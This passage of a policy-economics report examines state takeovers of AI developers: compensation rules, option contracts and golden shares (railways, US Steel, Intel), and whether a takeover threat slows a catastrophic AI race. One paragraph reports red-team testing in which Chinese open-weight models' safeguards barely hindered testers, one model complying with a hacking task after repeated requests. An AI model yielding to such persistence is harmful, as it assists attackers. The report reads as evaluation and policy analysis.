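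Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, finds that compensation does not distort investment if owners fund it through a tax on the value of their property. The tax works like an insurance premium, since owners who build more pay more, which cancels the incentive to overbuild. For AI, this would work only if developers paid a tax on the value of their own firms. If ordinary taxpayers funded the compensation, developers would still have reason to invest too much.

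### Spending to raise the payout

Owners may also spend money only to increase their compensation. Suppose the state pays the cost of buildings plus 15%, and a takeover is 90% likely. A dollar spent on a useless building brings the owners about $1.04 on average. At a 20% probability it brings only 23 cents, so such waste is a danger mainly when a takeover is very likely.

If the state pays the market price, owners can gain by pushing up the share price before the valuation date, for instance by delaying bad news. A fixed sum removes this incentive once it is set, but owners can still lobby over the amount. If a firm is worth $1.4 trillion and has a 10% chance of being taken over, raising the payment by one percent of the firm's value gives the owners an expected gain of $1.4 billion. They could spend nearly that much on lawyers and lobbyists without producing anything of use to society.

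### When the share price already reflects the takeover

Paying the market price may seem fair, but the price depends on what investors expect the state to pay. Suppose a firm would be worth $100 billion without a takeover, and the state promises 95% of the share price just before it acts. Ignoring interest, the firm's market value is

price = (1 − p) × $100bn + p × 0.95 × price

When p is 20%, the price is about $99 billion. When p is 90%, it falls to $69 billion, and the state pays less than $66 billion. The small shortfall between the payment and the market price has a large effect because investors deduct it from a price that it has already lowered. If they were certain of a takeover at the full market price, any price would satisfy the equation, so the market price would not show what the firm was worth.

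A low price also raises the question of who deserves compensation. In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman argued that people who buy property already under threat of being taken have no claim, because they paid less for it. Richard Epstein, and separately Fischel and Shapiro, replied that the seller had borne the loss. If a $100 billion firm faces a 20% chance of an unpaid takeover, its owners can sell it for only $80 billion. If the state then took the firm and unexpectedly paid the buyers $100 billion, the buyers would gain $20 billion and the sellers would still be $20 billion short. Compensation protects the sellers only if buyers expect it when they agree the price.

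Politicians and commentators had been publicly debating state ownership of AI companies for months before investors bought Anthropic's shares in November. The government could use Michelman's argument against those investors, but it would be weaker against staff who had earned their stock before a takeover seemed likely.

*Taking Compensation Private* (Bell and Parchomovsky, 2006) suggests letting owners name their own price and pay tax on it, instead of relying on the market. The tax discourages them from naming too high a price, but its rate has to match the risk of a takeover. If the tax is 2% a year and the yearly chance of a takeover is 5%, each dollar added to the price costs the owners 2 cents a year and brings them 5 cents on average, so they have reason to exaggerate as long as a higher price does not deter the state.

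### Paying for a dangerous business

A share price can also be too high, because it leaves out harm to other people that the company will never have to pay for. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company's prospectus has little about risks to the public. Suppose a firm worth $160 billion has a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Even if its owners lost everything, other people would bear more than $4.8 trillion of the damage, which at a 2% chance is an expected loss of about $97 billion. The firm's net value to society would then be about $63 billion. A state that paid $160 billion for it would be paying for profits that exist partly because other people bear the risk.

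Aisbett, Karp and McAusland (2008), in *Police-powers, regulatory takings and the efficient compensation of domestic and foreign investors*, find that compensation rules can subsidize risky industries in this way. The subsidy is smaller if the state does not have to compensate firms for regulations that protect the public. American courts already make some exceptions of this kind. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas close a brewery without paying its owner, because the state had judged brewing harmful. A 1992 ruling narrowed the exception by requiring compensation when a regulation makes land worthless, unless the owner's planned use would already have been a nuisance under the state's common law. Without such a limit, officials could avoid paying by calling any business dangerous.

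Cost is the most workable basis for compensating firms for data centers and chips, because accountants can check it and neither an expected takeover nor uninsured harm changes it. It works badly for research, because the state would pay as much for a failed training run as for a successful one that cost the same.

For the rest of the business, a fixed sum is easier to defend than the share price. A valuer could set it before a takeover looked likely and deduct an estimate of the uninsured harm, though that estimate would be very uncertain. The sum would also go out of date quickly. A sum based on Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion would have covered only 55% of the company's market value after its first day of trading in November. The state could revise the sum regularly, but owners who expected revisions to reflect their later investments would again have reason to overinvest whenever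 the state was likely to halt the work.

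## Golden shares and purchase options agreed in advance

A government and an AI developer could agree on the terms of a possible takeover before the developer builds its data centers, while the developer can still walk away. One way is a state call option, which gives the state the right to buy the firm or a stake in it later, at a set price or formula. Another is a golden share, which gives the state vetoes immediately and need not include a right to buy. Either can limit what the state may demand after the developer has spent its money. How much this encourages investment depends on the terms and on how easily the state can reopen them.

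### How an option contract restores investment

In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (1992, final version 1995), Nöldeke and Schmidt found that a simple contract can solve the hold-up problem if a court can tell whether the seller delivered. The buyer agrees to pay a base sum whatever happens, plus an option price if the seller chooses to deliver. The seller then invests. Later, both sides learn what delivery will cost and what it is worth to the buyer, and they can renegotiate.

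In an invented example, a company can deliver a computing system to a government at a cost of $80 million, or $20 million if it first invests in better equipment. The system is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 million or $50 million to the government. If it is worth $100 million, the equipment saves $60 million. If it is worth $50 million, the equipment allows a sale that would not otherwise happen, for a gain of $30 million. The average gain from the equipment is $45 million, so it is worth buying for $40 million.

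Without a contract, if the two sides later split the gains equally, the company recovers only $22.5 million on average and does not buy the equipment. Now suppose they agree on an option price of $65 million:

1. If the company has the equipment, it delivers for $20 million and earns $45 million.
2. If it lacks the equipment, $65 million does not cover its costs. When the system is worth $100 million, the government raises the price to $80 million, just enough to get it delivered. When the system is worth $50 million, there is no sale. The company earns nothing in either case.
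3. The equipment therefore brings the company $45 million, exactly what it brings both sides together, and the company buys it.

An option price of $20 million would give the company no reason to invest. At $80 million the equipment would bring the company $60 million, so it would spend too much on it. The general proof, in University of Helsinki's *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005), uses the same reasoning. A low option price leads to too little investment and a high one to too much. If the seller has a single best level of investment at every price, investment changes smoothly as the price rises, so some price in between gives the right amount. The base sum then divides the gains so that both sides are willing to sign.

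The buyer invests efficiently as well. The seller's earnings depend only on its own costs and the option price, so the buyer keeps the full benefit of making the system more useful. Georgiadis, in *Module 12*, uses a similar model to show that the seller has reason to invest even with no bargaining power, because investing makes its fallback under the contract more valuable and the buyer has to match that fallback.

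In this contract the seller decides whether to sell, whereas under a call option the state decides whether to buy. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* argues that an option held by the buyer can also produce efficient investment. The result depends on how seriously the seller takes the buyer's threat to do something wasteful unless it gets a better deal.

### When the investment mainly benefits the buyer

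The equipment in the example lowered the seller's own costs, but much of what an AI developer spends on a government system would instead make the system more useful to the government. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments cooperative. They find that when investments are cooperative and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, a contract may be no better than no contract.

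Suppose a developer can spend $40 million to raise a military model's value to the state from $50 million to $110 million. No one else wants the model, and handing it over costs nothing. If the developer has the right to sell at $90 million, it receives $90 million for either version and has no financial reason to improve the model. If the state instead has the right to buy at $90 million, that price is worth paying only for the improved version, but the state can decline to buy and then offer to split the gains equally. The developer would then get $55 million for the improved model and $25 million for the basic one. The $30 million difference is less than the improvement costs, so the developer still has no financial reason to make it.

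If both sides could commit never to renegotiate, the state would have to pay $90 million or go without, and the developer would make the improvement. Che and Hausch (1997, working-paper version) found that efficient contracts exist when both sides can make this commitment. A government would find it hard to make, because it can change the law as well as the contract.

Other customers improve the developer's bargaining position. Suppose businesses would pay $70 million for the improved model and $20 million for the basic one. The state then has to offer more than those sums, and an equal split of the remaining gains gives the developer $90 million for the improved model or $35 million for the basic one. The extra $55 million is enough for the developer to make the improvement even without a contract. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* finds more generally that option contracts lead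 to efficient investment when the investment's effect on the seller's fallback outweighs the hold-up. Otherwise, efficiency is difficult and often impossible to achieve. A commercial AI developer is therefore better protected than a weapons maker with one customer, unless the government also restricts the developer's other sales.

People may also respect a contract more than this theory assumes. *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, by Hoppe and Schmitz, reports a laboratory experiment with 490 participants in which option contracts significantly increased cooperative investment, even though the participants could renegotiate. But a participant in a laboratory faces much less temptation than a government that wants a trillion-dollar company.

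*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* (Evans 2002) gives a theoretical reason for optimism about purchase options. If bargaining can continue indefinitely, a contract can let one side set the terms and give the other a permanent option to accept them. Each side then invests because it expects worse terms if it does not. Sometimes one side also has to post a bond. But this is only one of several possible outcomes, and it depends on each side expecting the other to remember and punish bad behavior.

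### The railway option of 1844

Britain's Railway Regulation Act of 1844 gave the state an option to buy new passenger railways, but not existing ones, starting 21 years after Parliament authorized each line. An earlier proposal, reproduced by The Victorian Web, would have allowed purchase after 15 years. The Act's text, in the Irish Statute Book, required the Treasury to give three months' notice and pay 25 times the line's average yearly profit over the previous three years. If profits were below 10% of the shareholders' capital, the company could ask arbitrators to raise the price to reflect its prospects.

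If a line's profits reached 10% of capital, the Treasury could instead cut fares to bring profits down to that level. But it had to guarantee the 10% for as long as the lower fares lasted, and for 21 years it could not cut fares again or buy the line without the company's consent. The state could thus take future profits above 10%, but it had to cover any shortfall in a bad year.

The purchase formula rewarded investment much better than the tramway terms did, if the investment came early. An extension that earned £6,000 a year would add £150,000 to the price if it had been open for all three years used in the calculation, but only £50,000 if it opened for the last one. The formula also rewarded companies for neglecting maintenance. A company that skipped £10,000 of maintenance in each of those years would save £30,000 and raise the price by £250,000. The Act required audited accounts for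 the three years and let the Treasury inspect the books, but these checks would reveal false entries more easily than worn track.

The option did not deter investors. According to an article quoted by Farnworth, the network had reached some 8,000 miles by 1858, with most of the main trunk routes in place. Money was scarce by then, but the article attributes this to the collapse of the railway boom. A buyer who pays 25 times profits earns 4% a year, so the owners of a mature line had little to fear from the price. They also had reason to doubt that the state would ever buy, because the Act left the decision to a later Parliament, which would have to pass another Act to provide the money. No government used the option, and the state took over the railways in 1948 under a new law with different terms.

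This formula would not suit a young AI developer that makes no profit, because 25 times its profit would be zero. The price would depend entirely on the arbitrators.

### The US Steel golden share

In June 2025 Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel after President Trump made a national security agreement a condition of the deal (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The agreement gave the government a single "Class G" share. According to the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell the share and receives no income from it. The government paid nothing for the share and gained no right to buy the company.

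The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the US government a director and a set of vetoes. Holland and Alper report that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel need the president's consent to reduce or delay $14 billion of promised investment, move production or jobs abroad, or close or idle plants before certain dates. Nippon wanted the powers to end after three or four years, but officials insisted on making them permanent, according to The Daily Upside. Trump controls the share personally while he is president, but the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president, PublicSource reports.

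The government soon used its powers. In September 2025, according to press reports, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick warned that the president would block it. In November, Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

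The old shareholders lost nothing, because Nippon was buying them out. They had approved the sale more than a year before it closed, according to Fortune (2025), and the share price stayed close to Nippon's offer when the first details of the golden share came out. The vetoes constrained Nippon, which still went ahead and promised $11 billion of new investment by 2028. This does not show that such a share is harmless to investment, because Nippon needed the government's approval to buy the company.

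These vetoes mainly protect the state from hold-up by the company. Jingye gained leverage over Britain by preparing to close its furnaces there, but an owner of US Steel could not do the same. The vetoes also worsen the owner's hold-up problem by making it harder to leave. In the earlier example based on Grout's model, a veto that prevented the owner from selling or moving the equipment would raise the effective cost of each dollar of equipment from $1.26 to $1.43. A golden share that stopped an AI developer from moving chips or model weights abroad would similarly raise the effective cost of its later investments.

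### Intel's shares and warrant

The government's 2025 deal with Intel gave it shares and an option to buy more. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, the government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion and receive up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company. It would get most of them at $20.74 each and the rest at $20, below the market price. The option is a warrant to buy another 240.5 million newly issued shares at $20 each. The government can use it only within five years, and only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%.

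The deal gives the state little control, because the state has to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions for matters such as the company's relationship with the government. Exercising the whole warrant would raise the state's stake to only about 15% at the August 2025 share count. The warrant works as a penalty for selling the foundry, and because its exercise price is fixed, the penalty grows with Intel's share price. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the government's 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November, or roughly $141 and $55 each. At those prices, using the warrant to buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each would have given the government a gain of about $29 billion in June and $8.5 billion in November.

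Other investors were still willing to invest in Intel after the government took its stake. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of new Intel stock at $23.28 a share (Intel, 2025), a higher price than the government had paid. The later rise and fall in Intel's share price had many possible causes, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the state's stake. Intel warned that government ownership could harm its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales.

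How the government got its stake looks a lot like hold-up. Most of the $8.87 billion was grants that Intel had already won, and the company had spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects those grants were meant to support. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers that include Intel's notes of an August 2025 call with Shapiro, the lawyer who later joined US Steel's board. He warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Board minutes record that the directors did not find the terms attractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

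Intel's second filing, its *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, records that in return the government paid $5.7 billion immediately, dropped Intel's project milestones and gave up its right to a share of the projects' cash flow above certain levels. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the board and the Commerce Department, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms. A hearing is due on December 10, 2026.

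### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

The 2026 proposals for AI companies do not specify most of the terms that an option contract would set. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, which Congress has not enacted, would give the government a 50% stake in major AI producers. If the state gave nothing in return, this would be a one-off tax paid in shares. It would also be a takeover if the shares carried ordinary votes, because half the votes are enough to block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders.

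President Trump said he was open to partial government ownership. This would be closest to a partnership if the companies were free to refuse, but the Intel papers give reason to doubt that they would be. OpenAI's suggested gift of 5% from each leading developer would also be a partnership if it were voluntary, but a rule requiring every developer to take part would make it a tax. Either way, the 5% would not give the state control or a right to buy more. By early December, neither suggestion had led to a signed deal with a frontier developer.

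Any of these stakes would discourage investment mainly before the state received it. Once the state owns ordinary shares, it bears its part of the cost of each new project, because spending reduces its dividends or dilutes its holding along with everyone else's. A project that is profitable for the company is therefore still profitable for the private owners. But if the owners expect the state to take 5% today and another 20% after the next successful model, they have reason to invest less. A contract could reduce this fear by stating the most the state may ever take and the price of each further share.

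### Choosing the exercise price

An option agreement for an AI developer would need an exercise price, the amount the state pays if it decides to buy. The table compares four rules for setting that price, using the square-root firm with A = 10 and a takeover probability of 20%. The state's gain is the firm's value minus the price, and the last column shows that gain if a breakthrough doubled the firm's value after the owners had invested.

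| Exercise price | Investment ($bn) | Firm value ($bn) | State pays ($bn) | State's gain ($bn) | State's gain after a breakthrough ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $140 billion | 64 | 160 | 140 | 20 | 180 |
| Cost plus 10% | 105 | 205 | 116 | 89 | 295 |
| Average market price before the trigger | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 to 200 |
| $100 billion, plus half of any value above that | 81 | 180 | 140 | 40 | 130 |

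The table holds the takeover probability constant, but the state would be more likely to buy if it stood to gain a lot. Owners who foresaw this would invest less than the table shows. As with any compensation, whether $100 billion is the right amount to invest also depends on whether the state would keep using what it bought.

**A fixed price** is the simplest to enforce. Owners cannot raise it by padding their costs or promoting their shares. But they can take cash out of the firm without lowering it, so the contract has to limit dividends and asset sales. The price also goes out of date: ten months after the Intel deal, the warrant's $20 price was about a seventh of the market price. A state with such an option on a whole AI developer could buy the firm only if it became a great success, and leave the owners with the losses if it failed.

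Under **cost plus a return**, the table shows slightly too much investment, and the excess grows with the probability of a takeover. At 60%, the owners would invest $138 billion. They could also buy chips or services at inflated prices from companies they own, so the state would need auditors. Researchers would get no reward for finding a cheaper method. This rule gives the state by far the largest gain from a breakthrough, and so the strongest temptation to buy.

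**An average market price** rewards owners for success, but how much they receive depends on the averaging period. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion for four months and then $3 trillion for two, after investors learn of a new model. A six-month average would pay the owners about $1.7 trillion and a one-month average $3 trillion. The shorter period is easier to manipulate. Owners could push the price up, and officials could push it down with an export order or a public threat. An order that cut an otherwise steady share price by 30% for the last two months would reduce a six-month average by 10% and a one-month average by 30%. The contract could exclude the days after such an order, though the two sides would probably argue over which orders counted.

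**A floor with a shared upside** pays owners half as much for each extra dollar of value as the full market price would. It also gives the state less to gain from a breakthrough than a fixed price or cost plus 10%. The floor limits how far officials can reduce the payment by damaging the business first. But it also protects owners who have emptied the firm, so the state should deduct unusual payouts from the floor. Someone still has to value the firm to calculate the upside, and each side would lobby the valuer. This seems the best compromise for the research side of a developer, because the owners can't count on full payment for useless work and wouldn't expect to lose the whole gain from a success.

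All four rules depend on the state keeping its word. Intel told its shareholders that the Commerce Department could unilaterally amend its agreement with the company to comply with future federal law, that no other part of the government had promised to respect the agreement, and that enforcing a contract against a government is uncertain. If owners saw a 70% chance that the state would pay the agreed market price and a 30% chance that it would pay nothing, they would invest $88 billion instead of $100 billion.

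A bond like the one Evans describes would help if the state posted it, for example by placing money with a neutral party that would pay the owners if officials broke the contract. The Intel deal has a similar arrangement, but it favors the state. Intel put 158.7 million shares in escrow, to be released as the government paid for a program to make secure chips. If the government never pays some of the money, for whatever reason, it still receives half of the remaining shares for free.

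## Whether lower investment would make AI safer

Good purchase terms in a state takeover encourage an AI developer to invest more, but some people want it to invest less. They think private developers already spend too much on dangerous capabilities, so a takeover threat that makes owners hesitate to invest is useful. Their opponents expect this threat to weaken developers subject to American law and leave the work to developers outside its reach. Others think total investment matters less than how developers divide it between capability and safety.

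### The case for less investment

A developer's owners collect the profits from a more capable model but bear only part of the harm it might do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that firms have less reason to spend on safety when harm is delayed, hard to trace or spread across many people. A firm that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful one. Some insiders agree that the public bears the risk. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

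Fear of a catastrophe may not slow developers down. If a developer expects to suffer equally whoever causes the catastrophe, that loss does not affect its choice between going first and letting a rival go first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that making the catastrophe larger therefore does not deter developers. But if the state would take over only the winner of the race, a developer could avoid the takeover by letting a rival win.

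Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which developers take some account of catastrophe. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, but each lab counts only its own loss. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan sets the numbers so that the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that served only the labs' joint profits would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

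The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, so the labs would still be racing faster than was in their joint interest.

### When a takeover threat slows the race

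Gan does not include state takeovers, but it is easy to add them to the model. A lab accepts another month's delay only if waiting would reduce the total hazard, meaning the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (50%). With three labs the total is about 8.3%, and the labs race faster when the total is higher.

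| What the labs expect | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 50% | 75% |
| An unpaid takeover that is equally likely whatever they do | 50% | 75% |
| The state takes two-thirds of the winner's prize | 8% | 49% |
| A 5% yearly chance of an unpaid takeover until they finish | More than 75% | More than 79% |

If a takeover is equally likely whatever the labs do, it reduces the value of every outcome to them by the same proportion, so their best choice stays the same. This is consistent with the earlier result that takeover risk reduces investment, because in Gan's model computing power keeps growing regardless and labs choose only how to use it. The threat of a takeover could therefore lead owners to build fewer data centers without making them use those data centers more cautiously.

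If the state takes two-thirds of the winner's prize, π falls to 25%, so labs have less to gain from finishing first. In this case, a takeover works like a tax and gives about 11 months of extra time in the model. If the state paid the winner in full, this effect would disappear.

A yearly chance of losing the firm acts like a higher interest rate, as it does for the owners of an oil field. It raises the total rate from 8.3% to 9.5%, so the labs hurry. Whether the threat slows the labs therefore depends on whether success would trigger a takeover or the owners face the risk every year until they finish.

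### The case against weakening American developers

The main objection is that someone else will build the technology. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes the writer Scott Alexander's version, which is that efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and people elsewhere would then go fast. President Trump made a similar argument when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slowdown, warning that tighter safety rules could help China, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*.

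The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government ownership would discourage the private investment and competition that gave America its lead. It sees a steady supply of new American firms as the best way to compete with foreign rivals. R Street says little about catastrophic accidents, but its argument matters for safety if the firms that replace American developers are less careful or harder to control.

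There is evidence that some competitors of the leading American developers would be harder to control. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two such models from China and found that their safeguards barely hindered the testers. One model occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, though it can withdraw one that runs on its own computers. The White House's voluntary review reportedly does not cover open models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

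A threat that cut safety research would also reduce the main benefit of delay. In Gan's model, waiting helps because researchers use the time to learn how to make the next AI system safer. If they learned nothing, a longer wait would only add months of running dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. If safety research produced a quarter less knowledge each month, the chance of catastrophe in the race would rise from 75% to 89%.

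### The mix of capability and safety spending

Suppose, for illustration, that risk is proportional to capability spending divided by safety spending, and that a developer spends $100 billion on capability and $10 billion on safety. The prospect of a takeover then reduces its capability spending by 19%, as in the earlier example where the state would pay half of the firm's value.

| Capability spending ($bn) | Safety spending ($bn) | Ratio | Change in risk |
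|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10.0 | Starting point |
| 81 | 10 | 8.1 | 19% lower |
| 81 | 9 | 9.0 | 10% lower |
| 81 | 8.1 | 10.0 | None |
| 81 | 7 | 11.6 | 16% higher |

The cut in capability spending reduces risk only if safety spending falls by less than 19%. A takeover threat can raise or lower safety spending, depending on what triggers the takeover and what compensation is paid, so the size of the cut alone is not enough to determine whether the developer becomes safer.

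The ratio leaves out how capable the models are. A firm that spent $1 billion on capability and $100 million on safety would have the same ratio as the one in the first row, but its models would probably be much less dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) avoids this problem by using a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the capability a developer has reached with the highest level it can handle safely. Suppose a developer is at level 40 and can safely handle level 50. If capability rises by 10 a year and the safe level by 6, the developer passes the safe level after two and a half years. If both rates fall by 19%, the ratio stays the same, but the developer passes the safe level about seven months later, which gives it and the government more time to prepare.

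Gan's results also show that the ratio of capability research to safety research is a poor guide to risk on its own. Without a prize for speed, labs that put 5% of their computing power into safety put only 0.33% into capability research and face a 12% chance of catastrophe. Labs that put 25% into safety put 2.7% into capability research. Their ratio is higher, but their chance of catastrophe is only 8% because they learn about safety faster.

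The ratio also leaves out rivals' spending. Suppose the developer cuts its capability and safety budgets by 19% each, which frees $20.9 billion, and investors give all of it to a rival that spends $20 on capability for every dollar on safety. The industry's capability spending then rises by $0.9 billion and its safety spending falls by the same amount, although the first developer's ratio has not changed.

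Finally, some safety research needs frontier models. Researchers may be unable to study a dangerous behavior until a model is capable enough to show it, and capable models can help with the research. A cut in capability spending could therefore make each dollar spent on safety less useful. But *Against racing to AGI* argues that when developers race, AI systems at each level of capability have less time to contribute to safety research before the next level arrives. Gan allows for safety research to become more productive as models improve, but assumes that it does not when calculating the published numbers, so they can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

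Governments can also change the mix directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that subsidies raise safety investment, and that competition among the businesses that build products on a model generally does too. These businesses pay for failures, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% at every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster.

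### How far behind the followers are

The shorter a leader's head start, the less it can slow down before others catch up. Most measurements cover open-weight models, many of them Chinese:

| Who measured | What they compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

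Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the October result, also gives the group's estimate from a year earlier, a general lag of about three months. AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months on hacking through most of 2025. The lag is short on every measure, but the figures are inconsistent on whether it is shrinking.

Public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found in October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security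 fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

How followers keep up also matters. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) attributes much of the Chinese labs' progress to their open approach, in which wide use of a model leads to improvements and then to wider use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives copying a larger role. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. By training on the outputs of a leading model, a follower might get similar results with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. If the leader slows down or keeps its best model private, such a follower has less to copy.

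A modest cut in investment would shrink the leader's head start slowly. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so 19% less computing power makes research 10% slower. A leader with a six-month head start would then take about five years to lose it if followers continued at their old pace, and about ten if half of their progress came from copying the leader. If the leader alone paused completely, it would lose the same head start in six months, provided the followers' progress did not depend on the leader's. The fear of losing to China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long American pause than against a modest fall in investment.

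### Whether the investment would move elsewhere

Money, chips and customers differ in how easily they move between developers. A shareholder who thinks the government will take over Anthropic can sell the shares and buy Google's on the same day. Turning that money into a Chinese frontier model is harder, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Epoch AI notes that they can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud companies. In the short run, investment that leaves one American developer seems more likely to go to another, or to a company outside AI, than to China.

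Customers can switch to foreign developers faster than investors can. The Cairo Review argues that each time Washington gains more influence over releases, open models, particularly Chinese ones, become more attractive because users think Washington is less able to interfere with them. This would give foreign developers more users and more reason to invest, even without money from American investors. If the Chinese government took over a rival developer, it might slow that developer too by driving away its researchers.

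Nobody has yet measured how much AI investment has moved because of a takeover threat, and research on taxes leaves the same question open. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that firms may move computation to places with lower taxes, but they do not estimate how much. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use, which may provide some evidence of how firms respond. An American developer would gain less by moving its computers to escape a takeover than to escape a tax, since the government could still take over the company that owns them.

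### Whether the threat slows every firm or only the leader

A capability trigger affects the leading developer first. If it stops just short of the threshold, followers can catch up until several firms are at the same level, each able to cross it at any time. In Gan's model this could make the race worse. Two competing labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows.

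Slowing only one of three labs achieves much less than slowing them all. If one lab adopts the research share that the common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. Gan finds that with a smaller prize, the rivals could instead speed up in response to slight restraint.

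A credible threat to take over any developer that crossed the threshold would give American firms behind the leader the same reason to stop there. It would not affect Chinese developers unless Beijing did something similar. Political triggers are likely to deter even fewer firms. When officials quarrel with one company, its investors have a reason to hesitate and its rivals have a chance to take its customers.

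### A tax, a license or an agreed pause

A tax on computing power for capability research could reduce investment as much as a takeover threat, with less uncertainty. In the square-root example, an 11% tax reduces investment from $100 billion to $81 billion, just as a 20% chance of a takeover at half value does. The owners' expected profit is $90 billion under the tax and $81 billion under the takeover threat. The tax also gives the government $9 billion, whereas a takeover threat raises no money for safety unless the takeover happens. If the government spent all $9 billion on safety research, and the developer in the table kept its own safety budget at $10 billion, the ratio of capability spending to safety spending would fall from 10 to about 4.3.

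Faivre and Cen point out that the government already knows how to collect taxes, and that Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while other laws might need more votes. But taxing capability research alone would be difficult because developers could relabel it as safety research or work for customers. Electricity use is easier to measure, but taxing it would also raise the cost of safety research. A tax that began at a certain model size would encourage developers to stay just below that size, as a capability trigger would.

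A license would let officials stop particular projects without making every project more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how developers might first have to notify the government of very large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually obtain approval. A developer that refused could lose access to the advanced chips it needs. A license rewards safety work more directly than a takeover threat does, because better evidence of safety lets the developer proceed. In the AI Futures Project's example, a cap on each company's risk, enforced through outside assessments, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, a figure based on the group's judgment.

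Belfield's plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. If better methods let a small company train one with much less, officials might not notice. A takeover threat has a similar weakness, since a government cannot threaten a developer it does not know about.

An **agreed pause** or speed limit would do the most to slow the race if every important developer kept to it. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%, almost the same as the 49% that results when the state takes two-thirds of the winner's prize. But the labs would not keep a voluntary promise, because each would gain by speeding up while the others waited. The September White House accord sets no speed limit, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before, though its audits could still lower the risk.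 A binding limit would need inspectors and might raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be agreeing to restrain their research.

A threat of takeover can affect owners even before Congress passes a law or companies sign an agreement. But officials cannot set its strength, because that depends on what investors believe about p and C, and a new president or court ruling could suddenly change those beliefs. A tax or licensing requirement would slow development more reliably, and the government could design either one to protect safety research.

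### Public ownership for other reasons

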